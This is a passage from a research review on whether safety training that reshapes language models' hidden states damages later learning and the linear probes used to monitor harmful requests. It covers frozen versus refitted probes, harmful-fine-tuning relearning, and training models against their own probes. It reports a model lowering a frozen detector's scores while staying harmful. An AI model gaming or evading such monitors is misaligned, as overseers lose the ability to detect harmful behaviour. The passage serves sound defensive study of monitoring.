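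The improvement probably didn't come from geometry alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that simply penalised similarity in direction between different tokens' hidden states. It averaged 20.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 21.1 for ordinary pretraining and 23.6 for the full method. They conclude that the benefit comes from having something meaningful to predict. Rudman and Eickhoff found that a cosine penalty can move the mean of the hidden states towards zero without spreading them out, so the comparison would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had reported the penalised version's effective rank.

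### Later learning after defences that act on hidden states

*Representation Noising* (2024) provides the closest test of whether a model can still learn after training reshapes its representations. Its method, RepNoise, makes the hidden states of harmful texts resemble random noise so that the model is hard to fine-tune for harmful uses. It also trains the model to predict harmful text badly and harmless text well. In a plot of hidden states from Llama-2-7B-Chat, those of harmful texts were much less spread out after RepNoise.

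The defended model learned harmless tasks about as well as the original model, but it learned much less from harmful examples. The researchers fine-tuned both models on five datasets for generating text from structured data, such as weather reports, and scored the outputs by how many words matched a reference answer. The final scores were identical on four datasets, and the defended model scored slightly higher on the fifth (0.67 against 0.66). At the same learning rate, fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the original model's harmfulness score to 0.73 and the defended model's to only 0.12.

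These tasks are easy for the defence, however, because they are similar to each other and unrelated to harm. The theory predicts the most trouble on subjects such as toxicology. The test also compares scores at the end of training, so it could miss slower learning if the model catches up by then. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which a defended model should improve on a harmless task in about as many steps as an undefended one.

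*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports a similar test on a version of Llama-3-8B that had been defended against relearning dangerous biology. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%. The model can still learn economics, but without the same figures for an undefended model, we can't tell whether the defence slowed its learning.

For RMU and RepBend, the available evidence is about relearning harmful material. Xiao and colleagues used RMU to lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. After they fine-tuned it on 80% of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the rest returned to 54.6%. The two sets of facts had little in common, so the model had probably kept most of the knowledge and only needed a small change to use it again. Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend models can also relearn harmful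 content. Both results are evidence against the idea that the training permanently destroys what it disrupts, but neither shows how well these models learn something new.

Unlearning doesn't require collapse. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes PINT, a method that removes the link between the hidden states of forgotten text and the next token. Unlike RMU, PINT lets those hidden states differ from one another. If collapse turns out to harm later learning, developers could choose a loss that doesn't require it.

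Even defences designed to prevent learning often fail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four of them on image models and ran some tests on language models. When they changed the attacker's data, fine-tuning method or starting weights, the defended models often relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as undefended ones. A safety method that doesn't aim to block learning is therefore unlikely to fully block it by accident, though it could still slow it.

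## Whether probes still work after safety training

Developers use probes to catch harmful requests, so damage to probes would matter even if a safety-trained model kept all its abilities. The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning often makes a frozen probe less reliable, but that a refitted probe usually works about as well as the old one did on the original model. The exceptions come from losses that remove variation from the hidden states, as some safety losses do. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The main experiments didn't use circuit breakers, RepBend or RMU, so conclusions about those methods rest partly on reasoning from their formulas.

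### Shift, rotation and lost information

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. A probe's score is the first entry, and the probe flags a text as harmful if the score is above 0. Two harmful texts have hidden states (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two harmless texts have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1), so the probe classifies all four texts correctly.

If training subtracts 4 from the first entry of every state, the order of the scores doesn't change and AUROC stays at 1. But no score is above 0 any more, so the alarm rate falls to zero.

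If training instead rotates the states by a quarter turn, the difference between harmful and harmless texts moves into the second entry. The frozen probe then does no better than chance, but a new probe that reads the second entry classifies every text correctly. And if training sets the first entry to 0 for every text, the harmful and harmless texts occupy the same two points, and no probe can tell them apart.

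| What training does | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, harmful texts flagged | Refitted probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Shifts every state | 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Rotates every state | 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| Erases the first entry | 0.5 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |

Of the three failures, only erasing the entry destroys information. A developer can fix the other two by moving the threshold or training a new probe, but only after noticing them.

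### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model, both built from the same base. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by distillation, fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

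Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a dataset whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. He tested each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data. He also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the average representation of safe prompts to that of unsafe ones, had turned in each successor model.

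| Base model | Frozen probe on the base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: frozen probe | Distilled: refitted probe | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: frozen probe | Instruction-tuned: refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
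| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts from OR-Bench. The frozen probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than refitted ones.

Developers fine-tuned both kinds of successor to change their output text, and no loss term pushed harmful states away from where they had been. The study therefore shows that a probe can still work after heavy fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether a probe still works after representation reshaping, which targets the states the probe reads.

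### Why the rotation cost so little

Part of the answer is that the cosine of an angle falls slowly at first. Suppose the harmful and harmless states form two round clouds of equal spread, and let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by that spread. The best linear probe then has

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the clouds rotate by an angle θ and the probe doesn't, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. At 30 degrees that is 87%, so an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to 0.90. It would fall to 0.77 at 60 degrees and to 0.5 at 90.

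On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, somewhat more than the 82 to 86% this formula predicts. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector, so any part of the rotation that lies in other directions doesn't affect it. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it rests on four model families and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

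The successors were also easier to probe, since a refitted probe scored higher on every one of them than the original probe had on the base model. This gain offset some of the loss from rotation. On the distilled Llama model, for example, the original probe, kept frozen, scored 0.033 lower than the refitted one but only 0.011 lower than it had on the base model.

Rotation of this size seems to be a general effect of distillation. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them rotated about as much. The angle of rotation also didn't predict how much accuracy a probe lost.

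### What the probes respond to

A probe can still work after fine-tuning and yet be a poor monitor. Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone to test how much the probes detect beyond wording. The best text classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On the OR-Bench prompts, it scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, so most of the advantage over the text classifier disappeared for Llama.

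Tsatsos found that, at their default threshold of 0, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. But they also flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless near-boundary requests. A developer who blocked everything the probe flagged would refuse about a third of these harmless requests, even if the model itself refused none.

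The same frozen probes flagged 38 to 68% of the near-boundary requests on the distilled models. AUROC on the OR-Bench prompts had changed by no more than 0.042, so the extra alarms probably came from scores rising together while the threshold stayed fixed.

### Larger losses after fine-tuning with adapters

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage to frozen probes. Duan tested two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with rank-16 adapters trained on general instructions, safety behaviour or the removal of personal information. Frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC in 43% of the cases with these adapters and ended below 0.70 in 14%. Quantisation caused a loss of at least 0.05 in only 2% of cases.

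The size of the loss depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The next table pools all the updates, including quantisation.

| Probe for | Median AUROC before | Median change | Cases losing 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

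The two studies' results roughly agree on XSTest, the dataset both used. The choice of layer may explain some of the remaining difference. Tsatsos picked the layer where harmful and harmless prompts separated best, while Duan averaged over six layers from early to late.

Harmful-request probes got worse mainly after safety-style fine-tuning and barely changed after the privacy adapter (−0.017). So training a model on harmful requests seems to move the internal states that these probes read, even when the loss acts only on the text. AUROC also understates how much worse the probes become in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 points.

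Duan suggests that the probe for personal information is the most fragile because personal information is a narrow property and may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. If so, the participation ratio would be a poor predictor of that probe's failure, because it mostly reflects the directions with the most variance.

Very little of the information was lost, since refitting a probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. Another repair method needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and gives the mapped states to the frozen probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared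 with 0.855 before fine-tuning.

### Training a model against its own probes

The closest test of representation reshaping is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), because its loss acts directly on hidden states. The researchers first trained a probe to detect harmful answers, then trained the model to lower the probe's score. For a single linear probe with score z = w·h + b, the loss is

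L = max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

with the first term averaged over the tokens of the model's own answers. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the average and one with a score below −1 adds nothing. The KL term limits changes to the model's output on ordinary instructions. A more elaborate version replaces the single probe with 16 non-linear ones and adds up their penalties.

They used Mistral-7B, which had not been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals they had removed. They trained low-rank adapters for 50 steps and either kept the probe frozen or updated it after every step on the same 1,500 labelled answers. In a parallel experiment, they trained Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty.

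Training against frozen probes failed. The loss fell to zero, but answers to harmful requests still had an average harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes' scores for harmful and harmless answers dropped together until the harmful ones fell below the threshold, but the two groups stayed separable. The loss allows this because it penalises high probe scores on every answer and does not reward keeping the two groups apart.

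With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and Qwen3's honesty score on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose versions that kept at least 95% of the original average score on three capability tests. Those tests had only 485 questions in total, so the average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is roughly the largest drop the 95% rule allows.

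They then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The figures are for the best layer of each model.

| Model and property | AUROC before | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

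Probes could therefore read harmfulness and dishonesty almost as easily as before. The researchers cite Wehner and Fritz's 2025 study of toxicity, which reached a similar result.

The table is limited evidence about monitoring because the test texts came from the same datasets as the probes' training examples, and the harmfulness texts were existing answers, not ones the trained model had written. A smaller test on three other sets of texts gave mostly similar results. The largest drop was on Mistral, from 0.97 to 0.91, and chance could explain part of it with 100 texts per class. On MASK, probes for dishonesty scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so they were weak monitors even before training.

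The models' answers are a larger concern. At most 1% of replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. A large share were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral, and others changed the subject. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. In a similar answer, a new probe gave its highest score to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that had only learned to detect the word would also give it a high score.

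### When new probes fail too

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a case in which training destroyed information. Dingeto trained small transformers on invented stories, and probes could read facts such as a character's name or location from their hidden states. He then added a loss that pulled each hidden state towards a reconstruction of itself built from a short text description.

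A reconstruction like this always omits something. Suppose the state is (3, 2) and the reconstruction keeps only the first entry, giving (3, 0). Moving the state halfway towards the reconstruction gives (3, 1), and repeating the step shrinks the second entry towards zero, so any fact it recorded is gradually lost. Newly fitted probes became less accurate at every strength of the training loss that Dingeto tried, but the model's ability to predict text didn't change, so an ordinary benchmark could easily miss the lost information.

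In a separate experiment, he kept training a model after fitting probes to it. Within 1,500 further steps, the frozen probes had fallen to near chance in all three runs, but this time the information was intact. A map fitted without labels on about 7,000 pairs of old and new hidden states fully restored the probes. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and recovering the rest required stretching some directions relative to others.

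Several differences could explain why refitted probes failed in Dingeto's reconstruction experiment but worked after training against probes. The reconstruction loss shrinks every direction that the reconstruction leaves out, while the probe loss has no further effect once the probe's score falls below −1. Dingeto's probes also read specific facts, which are easier to lose than a broad distinction such as harmful versus harmless. Finally, Dingeto trained all the weights of a model whose hidden states had 256 entries, whereas Mistral and Llama have hidden states with 4,096 entries and received 50 steps of adapter training with a KL penalty.

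The loss function seems the most important of these for safety training. RMU and the triplet loss make the model's internal states for different harmful texts more alike, which removes variation much as Dingeto's loss did. New probes for the type of harm are therefore more likely to fail than new probes for harmfulness itself.

Information that training makes easy to read may also become harder to read later. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, with an extra loss that made selected words easy for a linear probe to identify. New probes then identified the correct word out of 64 with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32% after 250 steps of training without the extra loss, and to 17% after 2,000 steps, close to the level of a model that never had the loss. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. If a safety method makes harmfulness easier to read, later fine-tuning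 could undo that too.

### Moving probes between different models

If a simple map can transfer a probe from one company's model to another's, a developer should be able to repair a probe after a smaller change to a single model. Alpman and Altun (2026) tested transfer between models in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, using six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families. They ran 600 neutral sentences through two models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of hidden states, and applied it to a probe.

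This worked well for probes that detect a property of the prompt. On XSTest the median AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the target model. Probes kept between 94 and 99.5% of the AUROC in excess of 0.5 for XSTest, harmlessness data and the difficulty of mathematics problems, and 86% for the truth of statements.

Transfer was worse for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for a probe based on the difference between class averages, and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. Much of the drop occurred because the models give in on different prompts, so the correct labels differ between models. Safety training likewise changes which prompts a model refuses, so the old labels for any probe that predicts refusals may be wrong after training, even if the probe can still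 read the hidden states.

Alpman and Altun also give a reason to distrust angles between probes. On the mathematics task, the cosine between the transferred and newly trained probes was only about 0.13, yet the transferred probe kept about 95% of the AUROC above chance. When they fitted one type of probe to two halves of the same data on the same model, the directions were about 80 to 85 degrees apart, because many directions separated the classes almost equally well. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, the updated probes turned by up to 90 degrees during training. Some of that rotation may have come from this range of possible fits rather than from changes in the model, although the researchers reused the same labelled examples each time, which should reduce the effect.

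Thresholds transferred badly, as they had for Tsatsos. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset, the transferred probes flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. With a threshold set on XSTest's own safe prompts, the transferred probes caught 81% of the unsafe ones at 5% false alarms, compared with 86% for probes trained on the target model.

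### What to expect after circuit breakers and RMU

These repairs may work less well after representation reshaping. Distillation and ordinary fine-tuning seem to move all hidden states in broadly similar ways, so a map fitted on neutral sentences also works for harmful ones. Circuit breakers and similar methods aim to move the harmful states and leave the harmless ones alone. A map fitted on harmless text would then change almost nothing and leave the harmful states uncorrected. Realigning a probe after such training would probably require including harmful prompts among the paired texts.

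The effect on a frozen probe is also hard to predict from the circuit-breaker loss. Suppose hidden states have three entries and the probe reads the second. Harmful texts start at (10, 3, 0) and harmless ones at (10, −3, 0). The loss is zero for any new harmful state perpendicular to the old one. Training could therefore move harmful texts to (−3, 10, 0), which the probe would still classify as harmful, or to (3, −10, 0), which it would classify as harmless.

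| New harmful state | Frozen probe's score | Flagged above 0? | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 10, 0) | 10 | Yes | 1 |
| (0, 0, 20) | 0 | No | 1 |
| (3, −10, 0) | −10 | No | 0 |

All three states satisfy the loss equally well, and a new probe could separate each of them from the harmless texts. The frozen probe, however, can keep working, stop responding to harmful texts, or give completely reversed scores. RMU's effect is less random within a single run because it moves every harmful text to the same point, but the probe's score at that point depends on the random direction drawn before training.

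A developer can protect some probes from the effects of safety training by leaving the model's early layers untrained. Hidden states before the first trained layer can't change, so a probe that reads them gives the same scores as before. Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal as much by training layers 12 to 22 of Llama-2 as by training all 32, and training only those layers would not affect a probe at layer 11. The published version of circuit breakers puts adapters in every layer up to 20, so it leaves no early layers unchanged for a probe to read.

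### The argument over training on internals

Some writers, including Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argue that developers should not train on a model's internals at all. He argues that developers need interpretability tools to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and that training against a tool teaches the model to pass the tool's checks, so the tool may stop working when it is most needed. His evidence came from OpenAI's research on models' written reasoning, not from research on probes.

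Other researchers think training against probes should be studied experimentally before anyone forbids it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* agrees with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who argued in 2026 that both the benefits and the risks deserve study. Supporters of this research point out that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has shown that optimizing hidden states is worse than optimizing text. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons, may also be easier to specify in terms of the model's internal states. Training that damages one kind of probe does not necessarily damage other tools.

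Goodfire, an interpretability company, already advocates this idea. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the company described a method that uses a hallucination probe as a source of reward during training.

The results with frozen probes support Mowshowitz's warning about the particular detector used in training, since the model passed that detector without behaving better. But new probes still detected harmfulness, so the training had not hidden it from linear probes in general. In earlier studies, models sometimes evaded the detector and sometimes behaved better, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and how strongly the loss limited other changes.

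The objection applies less directly to circuit breakers, RepBend and RMU. Their losses contain no probe, so they don't reward a model for lowering a monitor's score. But they move harmful states away from where existing probes were trained to detect them, so a frozen probe can still give those states lower scores.

Suppressing a model's representation of danger may also remove something the model uses to behave well. *The Story So Far* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked internal features for security risks and unsafe code in its model Mythos. The model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had helped it recognise actions to avoid. Anthropic did this to a running model, not through training, but a training loss that disrupts harmful states could carry a similar risk.

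Supporters of the research disagree about whether to update the probe during training. Updating makes the method more effective, but it also keeps up the pressure on the model's representations, and some supporters expect that eventually no linear probe will be able to read the property. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* reports little sign of this at the best layer over 50 steps. But when a new probe was trained from scratch after every step, harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers.

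## How to measure the side effects

Each study so far has measured part of the problem, mostly on different models, so nobody knows whether lost rank, over-refusal and broken probes occur together. A small laboratory could measure all three on one open model such as Llama-3-8B, since a circuit-breaker run takes only 20 minutes on one GPU. The measurements and statistical tests below come from published work, apart from a few simple checks. The set of control models, the design of the causal test and the final table are new proposals, and nobody seems to have run the whole protocol. The results would apply to models of about the same size as the one tested.

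### The models to compare

The laboratory needs the original model, a reshaped one and two controls. One control should show what extra training does by itself. It can be trained for as long as the reshaped model, using the retain loss plus the ordinary next-token loss on the retain texts. With RMU, circuit breakers or RepBend, the retain loss alone would leave the model unchanged, because it has no effect until something else moves the hidden states. A model trained that way is still a useful check, because any difference between it and the original must be an error in the measurements. Liu and colleagues include "no-op" adapters among their checks for the same reason.

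The other control gets output-level safety training, such as DPO with refusals as the preferred answers, until attacks succeed against it as often as against the reshaped model, so that the comparison is fair. The laboratory can save copies during training, pick the one with the closest attack success rate, and confirm the match on new attacks. The match will be rough, because with 200 attacks and a success rate of 16.5%, the standard error is 2.6 points.

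The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval for such a rate. It draws a random sample from the test prompts, with repeats allowed, recomputes the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the bootstrap with 200 prompts, keeping all the answers to a prompt together. The resulting interval does not account for errors by the judge or differences between training runs.

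Differences between runs can be large. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision model for simulated control tasks ten times, changing only the random seed, and its representations collapsed in five of the runs. Three seeds are too few for a useful interval. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out that a 95% bootstrap interval from three runs is the range from the lowest result to the highest. Any given run has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of filling a whole resample, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. Ten circuit-breaker runs would take about three and a half hours.

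### Texts, layers and token positions

Researchers should measure the geometry of the representations separately on ordinary requests, near-boundary requests, harmful requests and unrelated technical text such as tax rules or engine repair. If these were pooled, the separation of harmful from harmless text could be mistaken for a loss of dimensions. The technical text tests whether the retain loss protects material unlike the data used to compute it. The near-boundary requests should not come from that data, so XSTest is unsuitable for the released circuit-breaker models, whose retain data includes it.

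All the models should process the same fixed prompts and answers. Liu and colleagues mark which tokens belong to the prompt, the early answer, the late answer and any refusal, and compute rank for each part. Computing rank at the last prompt token as well would show whether token position explains why Liu and colleagues saw rank fall while Li and colleagues saw it rise.

Testing four kinds of text at 32 layers gives 128 comparisons. Even if nothing had changed, about six would come out significant at the 5% level, so the laboratory should choose one layer and one position for its main test before looking at the data. The other comparisons can show where a change occurs.

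### Displacement and anisotropy

The simplest measurement is how far the hidden state of each text moves. If δᵢ is the displacement of text i and δ̄ the average displacement, then

average of ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average of ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖²

The movement of a model's internal states during training has two parts. The first is a shift shared by all the texts, which can make a probe's threshold wrong but doesn't change how the probe ranks the texts. The second is movement that differs between texts. For example, if two states move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (4, 1) and (2, −1), their displacements are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average squared displacement is 10, of which 9 comes from the shared shift and 1 from the movement that differs. It also helps to record the change in the states' length, since circuit breakers can make them much longer.

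Anisotropy should be measured both before and after centring the states, which means subtracting their mean. Before centring, the average cosine between states is enough. When all the states have the same length, it nearly equals the share of their squared length that comes from the common mean. In one set of runs, Sun and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.961, with variation between inputs making up 0.039 of the squared length. After centring, the measure should be the average squared cosine, because the plain average doesn't reflect how the states are spread around their mean.

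Every figure for effective rank should come with the total variance. In the same study, a group of completely collapsed models had an effective rank of 69.4, while healthy ones had 52.7. The collapsed models had almost no variation left between inputs, and their rank came from rounding errors.

### How sample size affects rank

XSTest has 450 prompts, so once the mean is subtracted, their hidden states can vary in at most 449 directions, even if each has 4,096 entries. Liu and colleagues normalise by width, so a model with hidden states of that size could not score above 0.11 on XSTest. Sun and colleagues divide by the smaller of the width and the number of samples minus one, which makes a score of 1 possible but doesn't remove the bias.

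The bias is easiest to see in the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that when all the entries of the hidden states are available, the measured value follows roughly

1/measured ≈ 1/(number of texts) + 1/true

The formula assumes states of similar length and fairly large numbers. It follows from the denominator of the participation ratio, which is in effect an average of squared dot products over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself. A text always lines up perfectly with itself, so these self-pairs make the cloud look narrower than it is.

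| True participation ratio | Measured with 450 texts | With 1,319 texts | With 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 93 | 98 |
| 500 | 237 | 363 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 569 | 833 |

Using the same texts before and after training doesn't solve the problem. If the true value fell by half, from 1,000 to 500, a researcher with 450 texts would measure a fall of only 24%, from 310 to 237. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the terms that pair a text with itself. On the hidden states of a large language model, their corrected estimate didn't depend on the number of texts. The correction doesn't apply to effective rank, so researchers should compute it at several sample sizes to see whether it has levelled off.

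Noise, by contrast, can raise the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this for token representations averaged over a limited number of contexts, where the leftover noise spreads evenly over all directions. The amount of noise differed 700-fold between training seeds. The remedy is to split the contexts in half, average each half separately, and use only the variation that the halves share.

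The rank of the weight changes is easy to misread. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured rank by counting the singular values above 1% of the largest. A fine-tuning update had 97% of full rank, but the difference between two random initialisations, which is pure noise, had 99.6%.

### What CKA misses

CKA is a convenient summary of how much a model's representations have changed, but it can miss changes other than rotation because it depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose hidden states have two entries, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and only the smaller one contains the answer to a task. Erasing that entry destroys the answer but lowers CKA by only five parts in a billion. CKA can also fall sharply when a model loses little that it needs. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) removed the highest-variance direction from synthetic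 data and CKA fell from 1 to 0.27, but language models can often do without their highest-variance directions.

The standard version of CKA also comes out too high in small samples. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors, spread evenly over d dimensions, it is about d/(d + n). With 450 texts and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.90, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that training had changed little. Real hidden states vary along fewer directions, so the error is usually smaller, but a debiased version of CKA should still be the default.

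Raju's measure of geometric stability changes under rotation. It splits the entries of the hidden states into two random halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of texts within each half, and takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits. A score near 1 means that the pairs of texts fall in nearly the same order of similarity whichever half is used. When Raju rotated one representation so that its entries lined up with its eigenvectors, the score dropped from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at exactly 1.

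This matters for probes that read only some of the entries. Raju trained linear probes on random halves of the features of 170 vision models. Among models whose features suited the task equally well, those with higher stability had more consistent probes on five of six datasets. But the stability score describes one model at a time, so two models can have the same score even if one is a rotated version of the other. Since a reshaped model starts from the original's weights, comparing the two models' hidden states on each text detects rotation more directly. Raju didn't test fine-tuned language models, and geometric stability is best treated as optional.

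### Testing for a drop in rank

Sun and colleagues offer a test that suits this comparison. They resample the inputs 10,000 times. For each resample, they compute the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's normalised effective rank to the reference model's. They count a drop only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below zero. They use the same resample for both models, so an unusual draw affects both. They resample whole video sequences instead of single frames. The equivalent for a language model is to resample whole texts, since tokens from one text are not independent.

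The test has two weaknesses. First, a resample of 450 texts contains only about 285 different ones, which lowers the ceiling on rank further. Both models have this ceiling, but it affects the one with the higher rank more. Drawing smaller samples without repeats would be a good check. Second, with enough texts even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant, so the laboratory should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, for example 10%.

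*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends first testing such a procedure on cases where the answer is known. It compares a model with itself, where there is no effect, and adds positive controls, where there is a known effect. The no-op model can serve as the case with no effect, and a model trained with RMU and a very weak retain loss can serve as the positive control.

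### Generated answers and individual changes

Tests of ordinary ability should require the model to write out its answers. Multiple-choice scores barely changed on a released RepBend model, even though it broke down partway through sums. For requests near the boundary of what the model should refuse, a judge should record helpful answers, refusals and garbled text separately.

Average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. If a model loses 60 answers and gains 60 others, its score is the same but its behaviour isn't. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tests such changes with an exact McNemar test. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, and losses and gains are really equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

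p = 2·Σᵢ C(b + c, i)·(1/2)^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With 40 losses and 27 gains on GSM8K, accuracy falls by one point and p is about 0.14, so chance could easily explain the fall. The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when few answers change, and the exact test avoids this.

Pass@k would reveal whether training has reduced the variety of solutions a model can find. Running k attempts once gives a noisy figure, so Li and colleagues make N attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and average

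pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

over the problems. This is the probability that k attempts drawn from the N include at least one correct one. They used N = 512. A small laboratory could use 200 problems with 64 attempts each and stop at k = 32.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 90% probability to a set of answers and only 75% of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Liu and colleagues include calibration in their measurements because refusal training can make a model's predictions more confident without making them more accurate. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a bootstrap that draws the same questions for each copy of a model it compares, because treating the copies' answers as independent would misstate the significance of a difference between them.

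### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

A model that solves 75% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,319) = 1.2 points

If a researcher treats the scores of two such models as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each score, or 1.7 points. Only a difference above 3.3 points would be significant at the 5% level, so a one-point loss would usually go unnoticed. *evalci* (2026) likewise reports that a two-point gap on a benchmark with a few thousand questions is often noise.

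Pairing two models' answers to each question makes the comparison much more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the difference between the models on each question instead of the difference between their averages. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then add no noise. If a share q of the answers changes between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n) for n questions. The last column of the table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point loss.

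| Share of answers that change | Standard error on GSM8K (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (unrelated models) | 1.69 | 3.3 | 29,400 |
| 18.75% | 1.19 | 2.3 | 14,700 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 1.2 | 3,900 |
| 2% | 0.39 | 0.8 | 1,600 |

The second row matches a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. For many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A model and its lightly fine-tuned copy should agree more often than this rule implies, but how often has to be measured.

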